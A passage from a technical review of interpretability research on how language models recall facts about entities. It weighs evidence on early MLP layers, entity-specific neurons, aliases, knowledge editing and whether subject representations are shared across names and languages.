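The other hypothesis is hashing followed by lookup. A hash function turns similar inputs into unrelated outputs. Likewise, the first MLP layers would give each full name a vector unrelated to those of other names, even names that share a token, and later MLP layers would map these vectors to sports.

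Hashing is useful because sums of tokens are misleading. Together, "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" contain the same four tokens as "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". A neuron that responds to a plain sum receives the same total input from both pairs, so if it fires for both real players, it must also fire for at least one mixed-up name. Hashing avoids this problem by giving each name its own vector.

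In its strong form, this hypothesis separates recognising the name from retrieving the fact. Hashing does not depend on knowledge of athletes, so famous and unknown names should be processed alike, and the sport should be unreadable until lookup begins. Instead, the MLP layers produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, even in the lowest layers. The sport became readable fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a more noticeable rise between layers 4 and 5.

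The results were consistent with a weaker version of the hashing hypothesis. Hashing requires the MLP layers to remove the additive structure of their input, and their outputs were 60% to 70% of the way there. The researchers think there may be some truth in the idea, but they found the partial version extremely hard to falsify. They say they mostly failed at their larger aim, which was to work out how the layers look up facts.

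The researchers did find one neuron in layer 5 that responds more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes. Removing it raised the model's average loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies evidence of baseball that is already in the state. When the researchers excluded the directions that carry such evidence, it still distinguished baseball players from others almost as well, with an AUROC of 83% instead of 88.7%. This looks more like retrieval than joining, since the players share a sport and not any part of their names.

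Google DeepMind's team also tested whether early layers do anything besides joining neighbouring tokens. They cut ordinary texts down to the last five or ten tokens and compared the last token's state with its state in the full text. The two states were similar in early layers and gradually diverged over roughly the first ten. Word fragments depended least on the distant text, and punctuation depended on it most. The match was incomplete even in the lowest layers, so these layers depend more on nearby tokens but also use distant ones.

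### Telling the two steps apart

Moving the pieces of a name to its last token is a separate, earlier step, at least in Pythia 2.8B and probably in the models that Busigin and Pinter tested. Recognising the combined name and retrieving facts about it seem much less separate. The early MLP layers do both, and an athlete's sport becomes readable in the same layers that combine the name. Google DeepMind's researchers concede that a clean division is impossible, because a surname's embedding often contains some information about the sport before any layer processes it.

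Hochman and colleagues found that a subject's state can be enough for the model to answer correctly even when the model can't write out the name from it. This also counts against a strict order, but only weakly, because their test accepted just one spelling of the name.

Joining name tokens alone is therefore a poor explanation of the early MLP effect. The best evidence against it is the comparison of nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the early MLP layers only identified him, damaging them should affect recall of every fact about him similarly, and it didn't. But the comparison covers one athlete in one model from 2023, and removing single neurons has small effects that other neurons may compensate for.

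A larger version of that comparison could separate joining name tokens from retrieving facts. The experimenter would take several hundred names with at least ten known facts each, remove groups of early MLP neurons at the last token of the name, and test the model's recall of every fact and its ability to repeat the name. Removals that disrupt joining should impair both name repetition and recall of all the facts, while removals that disrupt retrieval should impair recall of some facts and leave the other facts and name repetition intact. Running this experiment on layers 13 to 22 of GPT-2 XL would show how much of the original early site serves each function.

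## Whether different names for one entity lead to the same internal state

If the early MLP layers retrieve facts at the end of a name, those facts may be tied to the entity or only to one way of writing its name. When the name opens the prompt, rewording the rest can't distinguish these cases, because the states at the last subject token don't depend on the words that follow. A model that correctly completes both "The Space Needle is in the city of" and "The Space Needle can be found in" therefore uses the same states at that token for both prompts. Its success shows that it can interpret both wordings, but not that another name for the Space Needle would lead to the same states.

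Words before the name can change the internal state, but they don't change any lookup key made of the name's tokens. The informative test is to replace one name with another for the same entity, such as "FBI" with "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

### One neuron for one entity

Yona and colleagues searched for "entity cells", MLP neurons that each respond to one entity. The idea comes from the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person. They used 200 popular entities and seven models: three from the Qwen family, OLMo-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and OpenLLaMA-7B.

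For each entity, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded the activity of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They standardised each activity against 399 generic prompts, which gives a value z, and ranked the neurons by

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

In a made-up example, a neuron with z-values of 9 and 11 has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, so its score is 100. A neuron with values of 2 and 18 has the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so its score is 12.5. In the paper, the top-ranked neuron became the candidate cell. The paper reports using two prompts per entity and acknowledges that so few can make individual results unstable.

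In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities, although the search covered all 28 layers. The two exceptions were "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers multiplied their activity by a factor lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Suppression caused this kind of selective forgetting for 131 of the 200 neurons.

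Multiplying a neuron's activity by −3 makes it write the opposite of its usual vector, three times as strongly. This could disrupt recall even if other neurons would have compensated for the neuron being switched off. The Trump control is also a weaker test than it looks, because if Obama's neuron is nearly inactive at "Trump", multiplying its activity changes little there, whatever the neuron does for Obama.

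In the second test, the researchers tried to restore the model's knowledge of an entity whose name was missing. They replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X an average entity state, and then set one neuron to a value associated with the missing entity. They used the 109 of 262 questions that the model could answer with the name present. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions. Setting the missing entity's neuron restored 63.3% of the answers, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for another entity's neuron. Using several neurons instead of one raised the number of entities helped from 41 to 42 out of 79.

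For each entity, the researchers tried nine strengths of this intervention and reported the best result. The highest strength moved the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the entity's name normally would. They acknowledge that choosing the best result makes the success rate optimistic. The comparison with other entities' neurons is fair only if those neurons were tuned the same way. Still, the gap is large, which suggests that a single vector written in an early layer can give later layers enough information for the model to answer questions about an entity.

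### The same neuron under other names

Yona and colleagues tested whether these neurons depend on the wording of a name by repeating the search with other forms of three names. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron, in layer 2. "FBI" and its expanded form shared a neuron in layer 2, and "Paris" kept the same neuron in layer 1 across several scripts. Qwen2.5-7B has about half a million MLP neurons, so these matches are very unlikely to be chance. The FBI result is the most informative of the English ones because the acronym and the full name share no tokens, so their shared neuron is difficult to explain if each name has a wholly separate entry.

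But three entities are a small basis for a claim about entities in general, and the tests in the appendices use the same three in other Qwen models. The FBI isn't among the 200 entities, so its neuron has no reported suppression or injection result. The alias test shows that the same neuron is active under both names, but not that the model relies on it to answer questions under both names.

In the published list of neurons, "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" also have the same top neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", and "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". The last pair might count as one country, but the first is a city and a football club, and the second is a city and a person. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured the activity. A neuron that responds to "Madrid" at the end of any name would produce this overlap. But "Mexico" and "New Mexico"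 have different top neurons, so names with the same last word don't always share one.

Outside the Qwen family, the effects were weaker:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test | Of these, neurons that restored recall | Same top neuron under another form of the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 | 30% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 | 40% |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 | 30% |

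The percentages come from ten attempts for each kind of name change, so they are rough. Even 30% is far above chance, but it doesn't support the claim that the neuron usually stays the same. These models may also represent an entity with a group of neurons, which a ranking of single neurons could miss.

Within the Qwen family, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. This shows that the neurons persist through further training, but it isn't an independent replication, because the tuned model started as a copy of the base model. Qwen3-8B's candidate neurons were also in early layers, but their causal effects were weaker and the matches between forms of a name were less exact.

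### A token key with an entity-level output

A neuron that responds to several names can be token-keyed at its input and entity-level at its output. In simplified form, each neuron has one vector of input weights w and one vector of output weights u:

activity = g(w · state)

output = activity × u

Let g be the neuron's nonlinear function. Suppose w is the sum of two patterns, one matching the state at "FBI" and the other matching the state at "Investigation" after attention has brought in information from the earlier words. In a made-up example, each name matches its own pattern with a strength of 5 and the other pattern with a strength of 0. The neuron's input is then 5 for both names, so it writes the same vector, g(5) × u. That vector doesn't show which name the prompt used, although other parts of the state may still differ.

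This neuron's input side works as a lookup table with two entries, one for each name. A third name, such as "the Bureau", would have no effect until training had added a pattern for it. The neuron outputs one vector for the organisation, and later layers could attach any number of facts to that vector.

Any model with a shared entity state needs some process that connects different names to that state, because it has to learn whom a nickname refers to. The important questions are at which layer the internal states for different names converge and how many facts the model retrieves after that point.

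### Answers that depend on the name

If different names for an entity lead to internal states that are only partly the same, some of the model's answers should change when only the name changes. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a dataset for measuring this, built from Wikipedia redirects. A redirect is a title that forwards readers to an article under another title, such as "NYT" to "The New York Times".

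The dataset contains 14,672 facts from 16 relations. It pairs each subject's article title with one or more redirect titles, giving 15,888 pairs. Both titles in a pair have the same question and correct answer. Of the redirects, 8,667 are alternative names or abbreviations, 4,928 are spelling variants and 2,884 are common errors, and some belong to more than one group. The 13 models include Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 30B-A3B and GPT-4o-mini.

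Every model answered some questions correctly with one name for an entity but incorrectly with another. Spelling variants caused the fewest of these changes, alternative names and abbreviations caused the most, and common errors were generally in between. Initialisms such as "NYT" were especially difficult. Longer versions of a name were easier, possibly because they often contain parts of the usual one. In several model families, larger models tended to be more consistent, though not always. A second wording of the questions gave much the same pattern.

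A pilot experiment with Pythia-12B gives an idea of the size of the effect. It used 14,489 pairs from PopQA, the question set from which the 200 entities in the neuron study also came:

| | Right with the article title | Wrong with the article title |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the redirect | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong with the redirect | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Switching names changed whether the model answered correctly in 23.7% of the pairs. This figure understates the problem because the 6,775 pairs with two wrong answers count as consistent. The model answered 7,106 questions correctly with the article title, but got 2,821 of them (about 40%) wrong with the redirect.

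These failures have more than one possible cause. Pythia-12B gives David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answers "actor" for Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms. If the model never learned that Jack Back is Guetta, it would fail here even if it had an internal state for him that didn't depend on which name was used. The failure shows that this name doesn't lead to the fact, but his other names might still share a state. Sometimes a nickname works better than the name in the article title. The model answers "baseball" for the footballer José García Castro but gets his sport right when the question calls him Pepillo II.

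Nishida and colleagues also prompted Pythia-12B with questions about whether two names refer to the same entity. It answered "yes" for 33.4% of the pairs that do and "no" for 71.1% of the pairs that don't, a balanced accuracy of 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a model trained only to continue text may do badly on such questions even when it can use the link between two names.

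### Whether one name benefits from another

Researchers can also look for shared states less directly, by comparing a model's accuracy with how often each name appears in its training data. If the model had a separate list of facts for each name, its accuracy on questions about "Edson Arantes do Nascimento" should depend on how often it saw that name, not on how often it saw "Pelé". If the names share a state, text about "Pelé" should improve its answers for both names.

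Nishida and colleagues counted names in the training text of ten models and calculated partial correlations, which measure how two quantities are related after removing the linear effect of a third. For redirect names in Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.146 with the entity's total frequency after controlling for the name's own frequency. Its correlation with the name's own frequency was 0.064 after controlling for the entity's total frequency. For article titles, the corresponding values were 0.148 and −0.009. The entity's total frequency had a positive partial correlation with accuracy in all ten models.

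This is evidence against completely independent entries, and the researchers conclude that recall depends partly on the name used. The evidence is modest, because a partial correlation of 0.146 accounts for only about 2% of the remaining variation. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the frequency of the redirect name mattered more (0.114) than the frequency of the entity (0.065).

The counts also came from a program that links names in text to Wikipedia entries. If it miscounts individual names, the total for the entity may predict accuracy only because it is more reliable than the count for each name. Overlap between names could also explain the result. "Stan Covaleski" is a misspelling of "Stan Coveleski", and a mechanism that responds to fragments of a name could apply what the model learned about one spelling to the other. Repeating the analysis with only aliases that share no tokens would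 rule this out.

### Clusters of mentions

In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) compared hidden states directly to test whether mentions of the same entity form a cluster in GPT-2, two Llama 2 models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They repeated each sentence in the input and took the state at the last token of the second mention, because the state at the first mention can't contain information from the words after it.

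For each entity, they drew a cluster around the average of its mentions. The cluster's F1 score is high when it contains most of that entity's mentions and few of any other's. To measure how different an entity's names are, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one name into another, divided by the length of the longer name, and averaged over all pairs. For "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation", this gives 28/31, or about 0.90.

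Across all name differences, the models' average scores (the area under the F1 curve) were between 0.66 and about 0.8, well above those of static word vectors. In Llama-2-7B, the score rose from 0.3 at layer 0 to 0.81 at layer 8 and then declined. The clusters were clearest in layers 6 to 8, close to the layers from which the same model could write out a whole word from one state. In all the models, however, scores fell notably when the difference between names exceeded 0.8, as with the basketball club Saski Baskonia, also called Taugrés. Llama-2-7B scored only about 0.5 on such names. An acronym and its expansion usually differ this much, so the clusters are weakest for the names that would best distinguish an entity from its tokens.

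Two features of the method may make the states look more similar than they are. The researchers first reduced each state to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find directions that separate the entities. This can show that some part of the state identifies the entity, but not that the whole states are similar or that later layers use that part. Static word vectors went through the same reduction, so the reduction can't account for the whole score. The state at the second mention can also reflect the entire sentence. Articles about a basketball club mention games and seasons whichever name they use, and this shared context could make the states more similar. Inserting both names into the same sentences, along with the names of rival clubs, would be a better control.

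### States derived from descriptions

A description is an extreme kind of alias because it can identify something without using any part of its name. *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) studied descriptions of 200 common nouns in Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini. The prompt gave a description followed by "This object is called", and the experiment compared the state at "called" with the state at the object's name in a separate prompt.

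The right name was ranked against ten others matched for familiarity and length. At the best layer, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.76 in Qwen2, 0.90 in SmolLM2 and 0.91 in Phi-3, compared with 0.27 for chance. So the states after a description and after the name share something specific. Removing two directions closely tied to the name's tokens barely changed the scores.

The causal evidence appeared later in the models. The experiment inserted the state at "called" into a prompt without a description. The state from halfway up raised the log-probability of the right name by at most 0.15 nats more than the state from an unrelated description did, a factor of about 1.2 in probability. It had no advantage over the state from a description of a similar object. Three quarters of the way up, the advantage was 4.6 to 13.1 nats over unrelated descriptions and 0.7 to 4.3 nats over descriptions of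 similar objects.

This convergence happens where the model is about to produce the name, which resembles the late site more than the early one. Another measurement used only the description's own tokens and compared two descriptions of the same object that shared on average less than 4% of their words. In the middle layers, the right match among the 200 objects had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.70 and 0.86, compared with 0.26 to 0.33 for static embeddings. The models evidently represent more than the exact words, though descriptions of one object also tend to use related vocabulary.

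The results come from small models and everyday objects such as tools, not named entities. They show that different wordings can lead to similar states, but they provide little evidence about whether a model retrieves facts about the FBI from the same early state under both of its names. Cárdenas Piepereit also discloses that AI agents wrote the test items, ran the experiments and drafted the text, which makes independent replication more important.

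### Edits tested under an alias

Editing a model's facts can test this causally with real names. If "Prince" and "Prince Roger Nelson" have separate entries in the model, changing a fact under the first name should leave the old answer in place under the second. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) included this test in RippleEdits, the benchmark they introduced in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. For each edited fact, they took the subject's aliases from Wikidata and checked whether the model gave the new answer under those names.

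The edits carried over to other names for the subject in at least 86.8% of cases for every combination of model and method, including ROME in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Other consequences of an edit often did not hold. For example, only 5.5% of the logical implications of ROME edits held in GPT-J when the subjects were popular. A ROME edit affects another name only to the extent that the two names produce similar neuron activity in the edited layer, so the carryover to other names is evidence that many aliases already share much of that activity. By contrast, the single edit by Niu and colleagues worked for "toothache" but not for "tooth pain".

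Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked under the original name, and only test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The second condition helps by removing aliases that the model hadn't connected with the fact. The choice of aliases is a bigger problem, because an edit could carry over through tokens that two names share. For example, "Prince Roger Nelson" contains "Prince", and a person's full name and surname end in the same token. RippleEdits doesn't test whether edits spread to different subjects, so it can't show whether a change to Prince would also affect an unrelated person with a similar name.

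Later benchmarks haven't separated these possibilities. In *SUIT* (2025), two newer editing methods scored 100% on aliases over 100 edits to popular subjects, while MEMIT, an extension of ROME, scored 13.1%. MEMIT also scored only 7.4% on keeping other valid answers, so its edits may have caused wider damage rather than a specific failure on aliases. *UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines aliases with rewording, reversed relations and multi-step questions. ROME edits in GPT-J succeeded on 99.0% of the original prompts, but the edited model answered only 45.3% of these related questions correctly, up from 33.0% before the edit. The 45.3% figure covers all of these question types, so it doesn't measure performance on aliases alone.

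### Swapping the state of one name for another

A more direct test would insert the state at "FBI" into a prompt about another agency, do the same with the state from the full name, and compare the answers. Even if the answers matched, the model could still have separate entries for the two names.

The test becomes decisive with a fact that the model has learned under only one name. The experimenter could proceed as follows:

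1. Teach the model an invented fact about the "Federal Bureau of Investigation", without using the acronym, by changing only weights above a chosen layer.
2. Run a prompt that contains "FBI" and save the state at its last token after the chosen layer.
3. Insert that state at the last subject token of a question about another agency, and block later tokens from attending to the rest of that agency's name.
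4. Check whether the model answers with the invented fact.

The layers that produce the acronym's state are unchanged, and the acronym played no part in the training. If the invented fact appears, later layers must be reading it from something the two states have in common. Repeating the experiment with different cut-off layers would show where the names converge. The fact should appear from some layer upwards if the names lead to a shared entity state, but at no layer if the lookup stays tied to each name.

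The full name's own state should also produce the fact, to show that the insertion works. If the state for "CIA" produces it too, the model has learned something about agencies in general. The aliases should share no tokens with the trained name, and the model should already answer ordinary questions correctly under both names. An easier approximation would be to repeat the RippleEdits alias test with names that meet these conditions, editing a different layer each time.

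*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) describes a closely related swap, which changes the entity rather than the name used for it. It inserts the state of a known entity at the same position in a prompt about an unknown one and measures how far the prediction moves towards the known entity's answer, for instance from "Warriors" to "Lakers". A literature search found no published swap between aliases, either in the simple form or with a newly taught fact, although one may exist.

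## Whether subject states are shared across languages

A translated name is an alias that often has no tokens in common with the original. "Germany" and the Russian "Германия" refer to the same country but are written in different alphabets. A lookup keyed on tokens would need a separate entry for each name. A model with an abstract entity representation could answer a Russian question using a fact it had learned only from English text.

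The test is weaker when a name has the same spelling in both languages. "Canada" is also "Canada" in Dutch and French, and most people's names are spelled the same in languages that use the Latin alphabet, so a single entry keyed to the name's tokens could work for several languages. Results for Russian, Korean, Arabic or Persian are therefore more informative than results for Dutch. The neuron that Yona and colleagues found for "Paris" in several scripts may reflect a shared state, but this evidence covers only one city.

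### Causal traces in other languages

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) traced XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5 in English and ten other languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) predict the next token, as GPT models do. mT5 (3.7 billion) has an encoder, which processes the whole prompt without a causal mask, and a decoder, which produces the answer. The researchers added noise to the subject, restored about an eighth of the layers at a time and measured recovery in raw scores instead of probabilities.

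Within each model, the traces were very similar across languages, but the models differed from one another:

- EuroLLM has an early MLP site at the last subject token, in the lower layers.
- mT5 has one at the same token, but it extends through the whole encoder. The first subject token matters almost as much, perhaps because it also has access to the full name when there is no mask.
- XGLM has no early site in its MLP or attention outputs, even in English.

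XGLM is an exception to a pattern found in every other transformer traced at the subject's tokens. The paper's summary describes the early MLP site as consistent across models, but that description fits only two of the three.

Attention dominates the late site in GPT-2 XL, but in all three multilingual models, restoring MLP outputs at the last token also had a strong effect. For most languages, the MLP layers of XGLM and EuroLLM produced the answer at the last token without an attention layer having produced it first. As in the English models, subject information reaches the last token mainly in the upper layers.

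Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, traced capital-city facts in Aya-23-35B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mixtral-8x22B and Gemma-2-27B. They translated English prompts such as "The capital of Canada is" into German, Dutch and French. In every model, the causal effects appeared in similar layers across languages, with one site at the subject's tokens in the middle layers and another in higher layers. They suggest that the model may identify the entity at the subject's tokens and recall the attribute later.

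A model could have early sites at similar layers in German and English without using the same representation for both. A causal trace compares damaged and clean prompts within one language, and never puts a German state into an English prompt. If layer 10 had one set of neurons for "Germany" and an unrelated set for "Deutschland", both traces would peak at layer 10. The model also needs a few layers to combine the tokens of a name in either language, which would place the early sites at similar depths even if it had learned every fact separately in each language.

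Schut and colleagues therefore also mixed hidden states. If h is the state for a fact, they asked whether it splits into a part for the answer and a part for the language:

h(English prompt) = h(Ottawa) + h(English)

h(Dutch prompt) = h(Ottawa) + h(Dutch)

In that case, a weighted average of the two states should still give Ottawa, and only the output language should change. For most models, accuracy with the averaged state was between the accuracies in the two languages, and the models were most likely to answer in English.

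However, the mixture would probably give the right city even without a shared part, because both halves support Ottawa, one as an English answer and the other as a Dutch answer. "Canada" and "Ottawa" are also spelled the same in both languages.

Schut and colleagues argue that models make their choices in a shared space that is close to English. In one experiment, they pushed models towards a topic by adding a vector to the hidden states. Vectors computed from English text worked best, even for output in other languages. The topics were ordinary words such as "animal" and "bus", so this experiment doesn't show how a model represents a named entity.

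### An English request and a Russian subject

Fierro and colleagues patched hidden states across languages. They took the hidden state at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it at the last token of a prompt in another language, after the same layer. They left the states at the second prompt's subject unchanged.

The first experiment used two English prompts. Inserting the state from "The capital of France is" into "The language spoken in Germany is" made the model answer "Berlin" over one range of layers and "Paris" at higher layers. At the layers that gave "Berlin", the inserted state already contained the request for a capital but not the answer, and the model took the subject, Germany, from the receiving prompt.

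The next experiment changed the language and kept the relation. Suppose the English prompt asks for the capital of France and the receiving prompt asks, in Russian, for the capital of Germany. The answer then shows what the inserted state contained:

| Answer | Content of the inserted state |
|---|---|
| Берлин (Berlin, in Russian) | Nothing that changes the Russian answer |
| Berlin | The output language, but not yet the answer |
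| Париж (Paris, in Russian) | The answer, but not yet the output language |
| Paris | The finished English answer |

"Berlin" is the informative result. The inserted state comes from a prompt about France, so Germany must have come from the Russian name, yet the answer is in English. EuroLLM gave answers of this kind for 63.5% of the Russian pairs and answers like "Париж" for only 4.6%. These figures include only cases in which the spelling of the answer reveals its language.

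A third experiment kept the subject and changed the language and the relation. The English prompt was about the capital of France, and the receiving prompt, in Russian, was about France's official language. EuroLLM often answered "Париж" (Paris), the correct answer to the English prompt, but written in Russian.

| Receiving language | EuroLLM: its subject, answered in English | EuroLLM: the English request, answered in its language | mT5: its subject, answered in English | mT5: the English request, answered in its language |
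|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34.2% | 41.7% | 21.5% | 0.8% |
| Turkish | 25.4% | 56.9% | 26.2% | 2.9% |
| Russian | 63.5% | 61.7% | 36.1% | 6.3% |
| Korean | 75.7% | 71.4% | 32.3% | 2.4% |
| Arabic | 65.7% | 52.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% |
| Vietnamese | 16.1% | 3.9% | 20.2% | 1.0% |

In these layers, the inserted state seems to contain the request for a capital but neither the answer nor the output language. If it already contained Paris as a language-independent concept, which the Russian prompt then put into words, the experiment with two different countries should have regularly produced "Париж", but it rarely did. XGLM's results also fit this explanation. In mT5, the request and the output language reach the last token at around the same layers, so the experiment couldn't separate them.

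Fierro and colleagues conclude that the representations of subject and relation are largely language-independent, because a request formed in English works on a subject named in Russian. They call extraction language-specific because information about the output language reaches the last token just before the model extracts the answer.

The high rates for Korean, Russian and Arabic strengthen this conclusion, since shared spelling can't explain them. A table of facts stored only in Russian would also be unlikely to produce English answers. However, some of the samples are less independent than they look. For Persian, the language experiment produced the English answer in 64.0% of 734 pairs, but EuroLLM completes only 31 Persian facts correctly, so the same facts must recur in many pairs.

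The conclusion about the subject is also stronger than the evidence supports, because the intervention did not change the subject's state. The experiment shows that later layers can use the state at "Германия" to produce an English answer, but not that this state matches the one at "Germany". As with "FBI" and its full name, the model could have a separate entry for each name, keyed to its tokens, and both entries could supply the same attribute. Here that attribute would be a language-independent representation of Berlin, which an English request could extract from either state.

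### Inserting the subject instead of the request

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) applies the intervention to the subject, using twelve-layer models each trained on a single language. The researchers take the state at the last token of a country's name in one model and insert it into another model's prompt about a different country. Separately trained models arrange their states differently, so the researchers first rotate the state to fit the receiving model. They compare the results with those from unrotated states, random states and states from the receiving model itself.

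The experiment covers 870 country pairs per language combination and counts any increase in the probability of the inserted country's capital as a success. Success would show that two models had learned similar arrangements of countries, not that one multilingual model uses a single state for a country's names in both languages. The same insertion could be tried within one multilingual model, where no rotation should be necessary if the two names lead to the same state.

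Better-known evidence comes from translation prompts. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas and colleagues took the state at the last token of a German-to-Italian prompt and inserted it into a French-to-Chinese prompt with a different word to translate. From 200 pairs of prompts, they concluded that models represent a concept separately from the language that expresses it.

This evidence concerns common words, not named entities. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) uses the same method during the training of a multilingual model and gives "mill" and its French translation "moulin" as an example. Such words occur in many contexts in every large language, so a model has many chances to connect them. An obscure theologian's name may occur only a few times in one language and never in another. The task also requires only translation, so a model could succeed without retrieving any fact about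 the word's meaning.

### Different neurons for the same fact

Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models*, found both shared and separate representations in mBERT, a small 2018 model trained on Wikipedia in 103 languages to fill in blanks rather than continue text. For each fact that mBERT completed correctly, they identified the 50 neurons whose activity differed most from the average for other facts with the same relation, then compared these sets between languages.

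For a sentence about where William Pitt the Younger worked, the active neurons were similar in English and German, and similar in Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs. Over all shared facts, the average overlap between two languages (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.24, or about 19 neurons in common with 50 per language. The overlap didn't follow geography and depended heavily on the individual fact. English and Chinese had similar active neurons for some facts about products developed by Google, a name that Chinese text often keeps in Latin letters.

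These results count against the idea that a multilingual model stores every fact once and uses it in all languages. They are weaker evidence against a shared subject state, because Zhao and colleagues measured the neurons at the blank, where the model produces the answer. An English answer and a Malay answer are different words, so they may need different neurons even if both come from the same state at "William Pitt the Younger". Fierro and colleagues also found that extraction depends on the language. The neuron measurements are correlational, since the researchers didn't switch the neurons off.

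To look for transfer between languages, Zhao and colleagues checked whether the subject and answer of each fact the model completed correctly appeared together anywhere in that language's Wikipedia text. Some never did. Many of these facts were easy to guess, such as that Sega owns Sega Sports R&D, or that a person with a Korean name speaks Korean. After setting these aside, the researchers still found a smaller number in languages such as Albanian and Slovenian, and concluded that transfer exists but is limited. A model could guess some of the remaining facts too, such as that Jean-Baptiste-Claude Chatelain was born in Paris.

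### Removing the subject from the Persian text

Changing the training data and training again shows where a model learned a fact more reliably than searching the old data does. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued its training on Persian text from which they had removed certain facts. English and Persian have different scripts and almost no vocabulary in common. The model has 572 million parameters and was trained on about 187 billion tokens of English, then roughly 60 billion tokens of Persian. The researchers mixed some English into the second stage to keep the model from losing what it had already learned.

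They tested 500 facts, such as Einstein's death in Princeton. For each one, the model had to rank the right answer above four wrong ones of the same kind. The harder version used closely related wrong answers, such as other large cities in the same country, to make guessing from the name less useful. The model was right about slightly more than half of the facts in English. In Persian, its accuracy depended on the training text:

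| Persian training text | Right in Persian | Right in Persian, for facts it got right in English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| Complete | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| Without sentences that contain both subject and answer | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| Without any sentence that contains the subject | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| With neutral sentences in place of those about the subject | 28.0% | 35.6% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% | 61.6% |

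Removing sentences that contain both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy only moderately. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model still learned some facts from passages that mention the subject in one sentence and the answer in another. Removing every mention of the subject lowered accuracy to 32.4%, which is 6.4 percentage points above the English-only model, compared with a gain of 20.6 points from the complete Persian text. Removing unrelated sentences had almost no effect, so the drop wasn't caused by having less text.

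Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian. With all mentions of the subject removed, the model got 39.9% of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 24.4% of those it didn't know. The English-only model had hardly any gap (27.5% against 24.1%), so easier facts can't fully explain the difference. Transfer was close to the baseline for subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in the English text. For subjects that appeared 100,000 to 10 million times, the model got 46% to 51% right in Persian.

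Oji and colleagues conclude that the model transfers only a small part of its English knowledge. This is good evidence that a fact learned in English doesn't automatically become available in Persian. It is much weaker evidence against a shared entity state, because the intervention removed the name along with the facts. The researchers deleted sentences with any known Persian form of the subject's name, including short forms such as a surname, so the test used a name the model had never processed in training.

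The model could still work out some names from their letters, since it could learn from other names how Persian spelling represents foreign sounds. That might account for part of the remaining transfer, but it would be an unreliable way to recognise Einstein.

The version with neutral sentences restored the Persian name. Oji and colleagues wrote 100 sentences for each type of subject, such as people or cities, and made sure each sentence was true of every subject of that type, so the sentences made the name familiar without connecting it to a particular subject. On statements, accuracy fell to 28.0%, and the researchers suggest that the model may have formed a shallow, Persian-only representation of the name. On questions, this version scored 2.9 points higher than the version without the name, so the harm may depend on the test format.

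### A shared state that a new name doesn't reach

Poor transfer between languages is compatible with a shared subject state if the model has to learn separately which names lead to it. Suppose a model has learned from English text to turn "Albert Einstein" into a state from which later layers can retrieve Princeton. If his name never appears in the Persian training text, the model doesn't learn which Persian spelling should produce that state. Later layers could use the state to retrieve the fact in any language, but a Persian question doesn't activate it.

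Such a model needs the following steps to answer in Persian:

1. Link the Persian name to the entity state.
2. Retrieve the place of death from that state.
3. Express the answer in Persian.

A failure at any step gives a wrong answer. For example, if a model linked half of the Persian names correctly and completed the other two steps in 80% of those cases, it would recall only 40% of the facts, even though it stored each fact just once. EuroLLM's success with Russian subjects is therefore consistent with the poor transfer to Persian. Fierro and colleagues tested only facts that EuroLLM already completed correctly in the other language, which excluded most names that the model had failed to link.

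*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) supports the view that this link matters. In its experiments, models rarely gave consistent answers across languages when they failed to match the names of the subject and the answer between those languages. Prompts that helped with this matching also improved recall, apparently by bringing the names into a shared space that favours English. The linking account predicts this association between matching and recall, although both could improve simply because an entity is well known.

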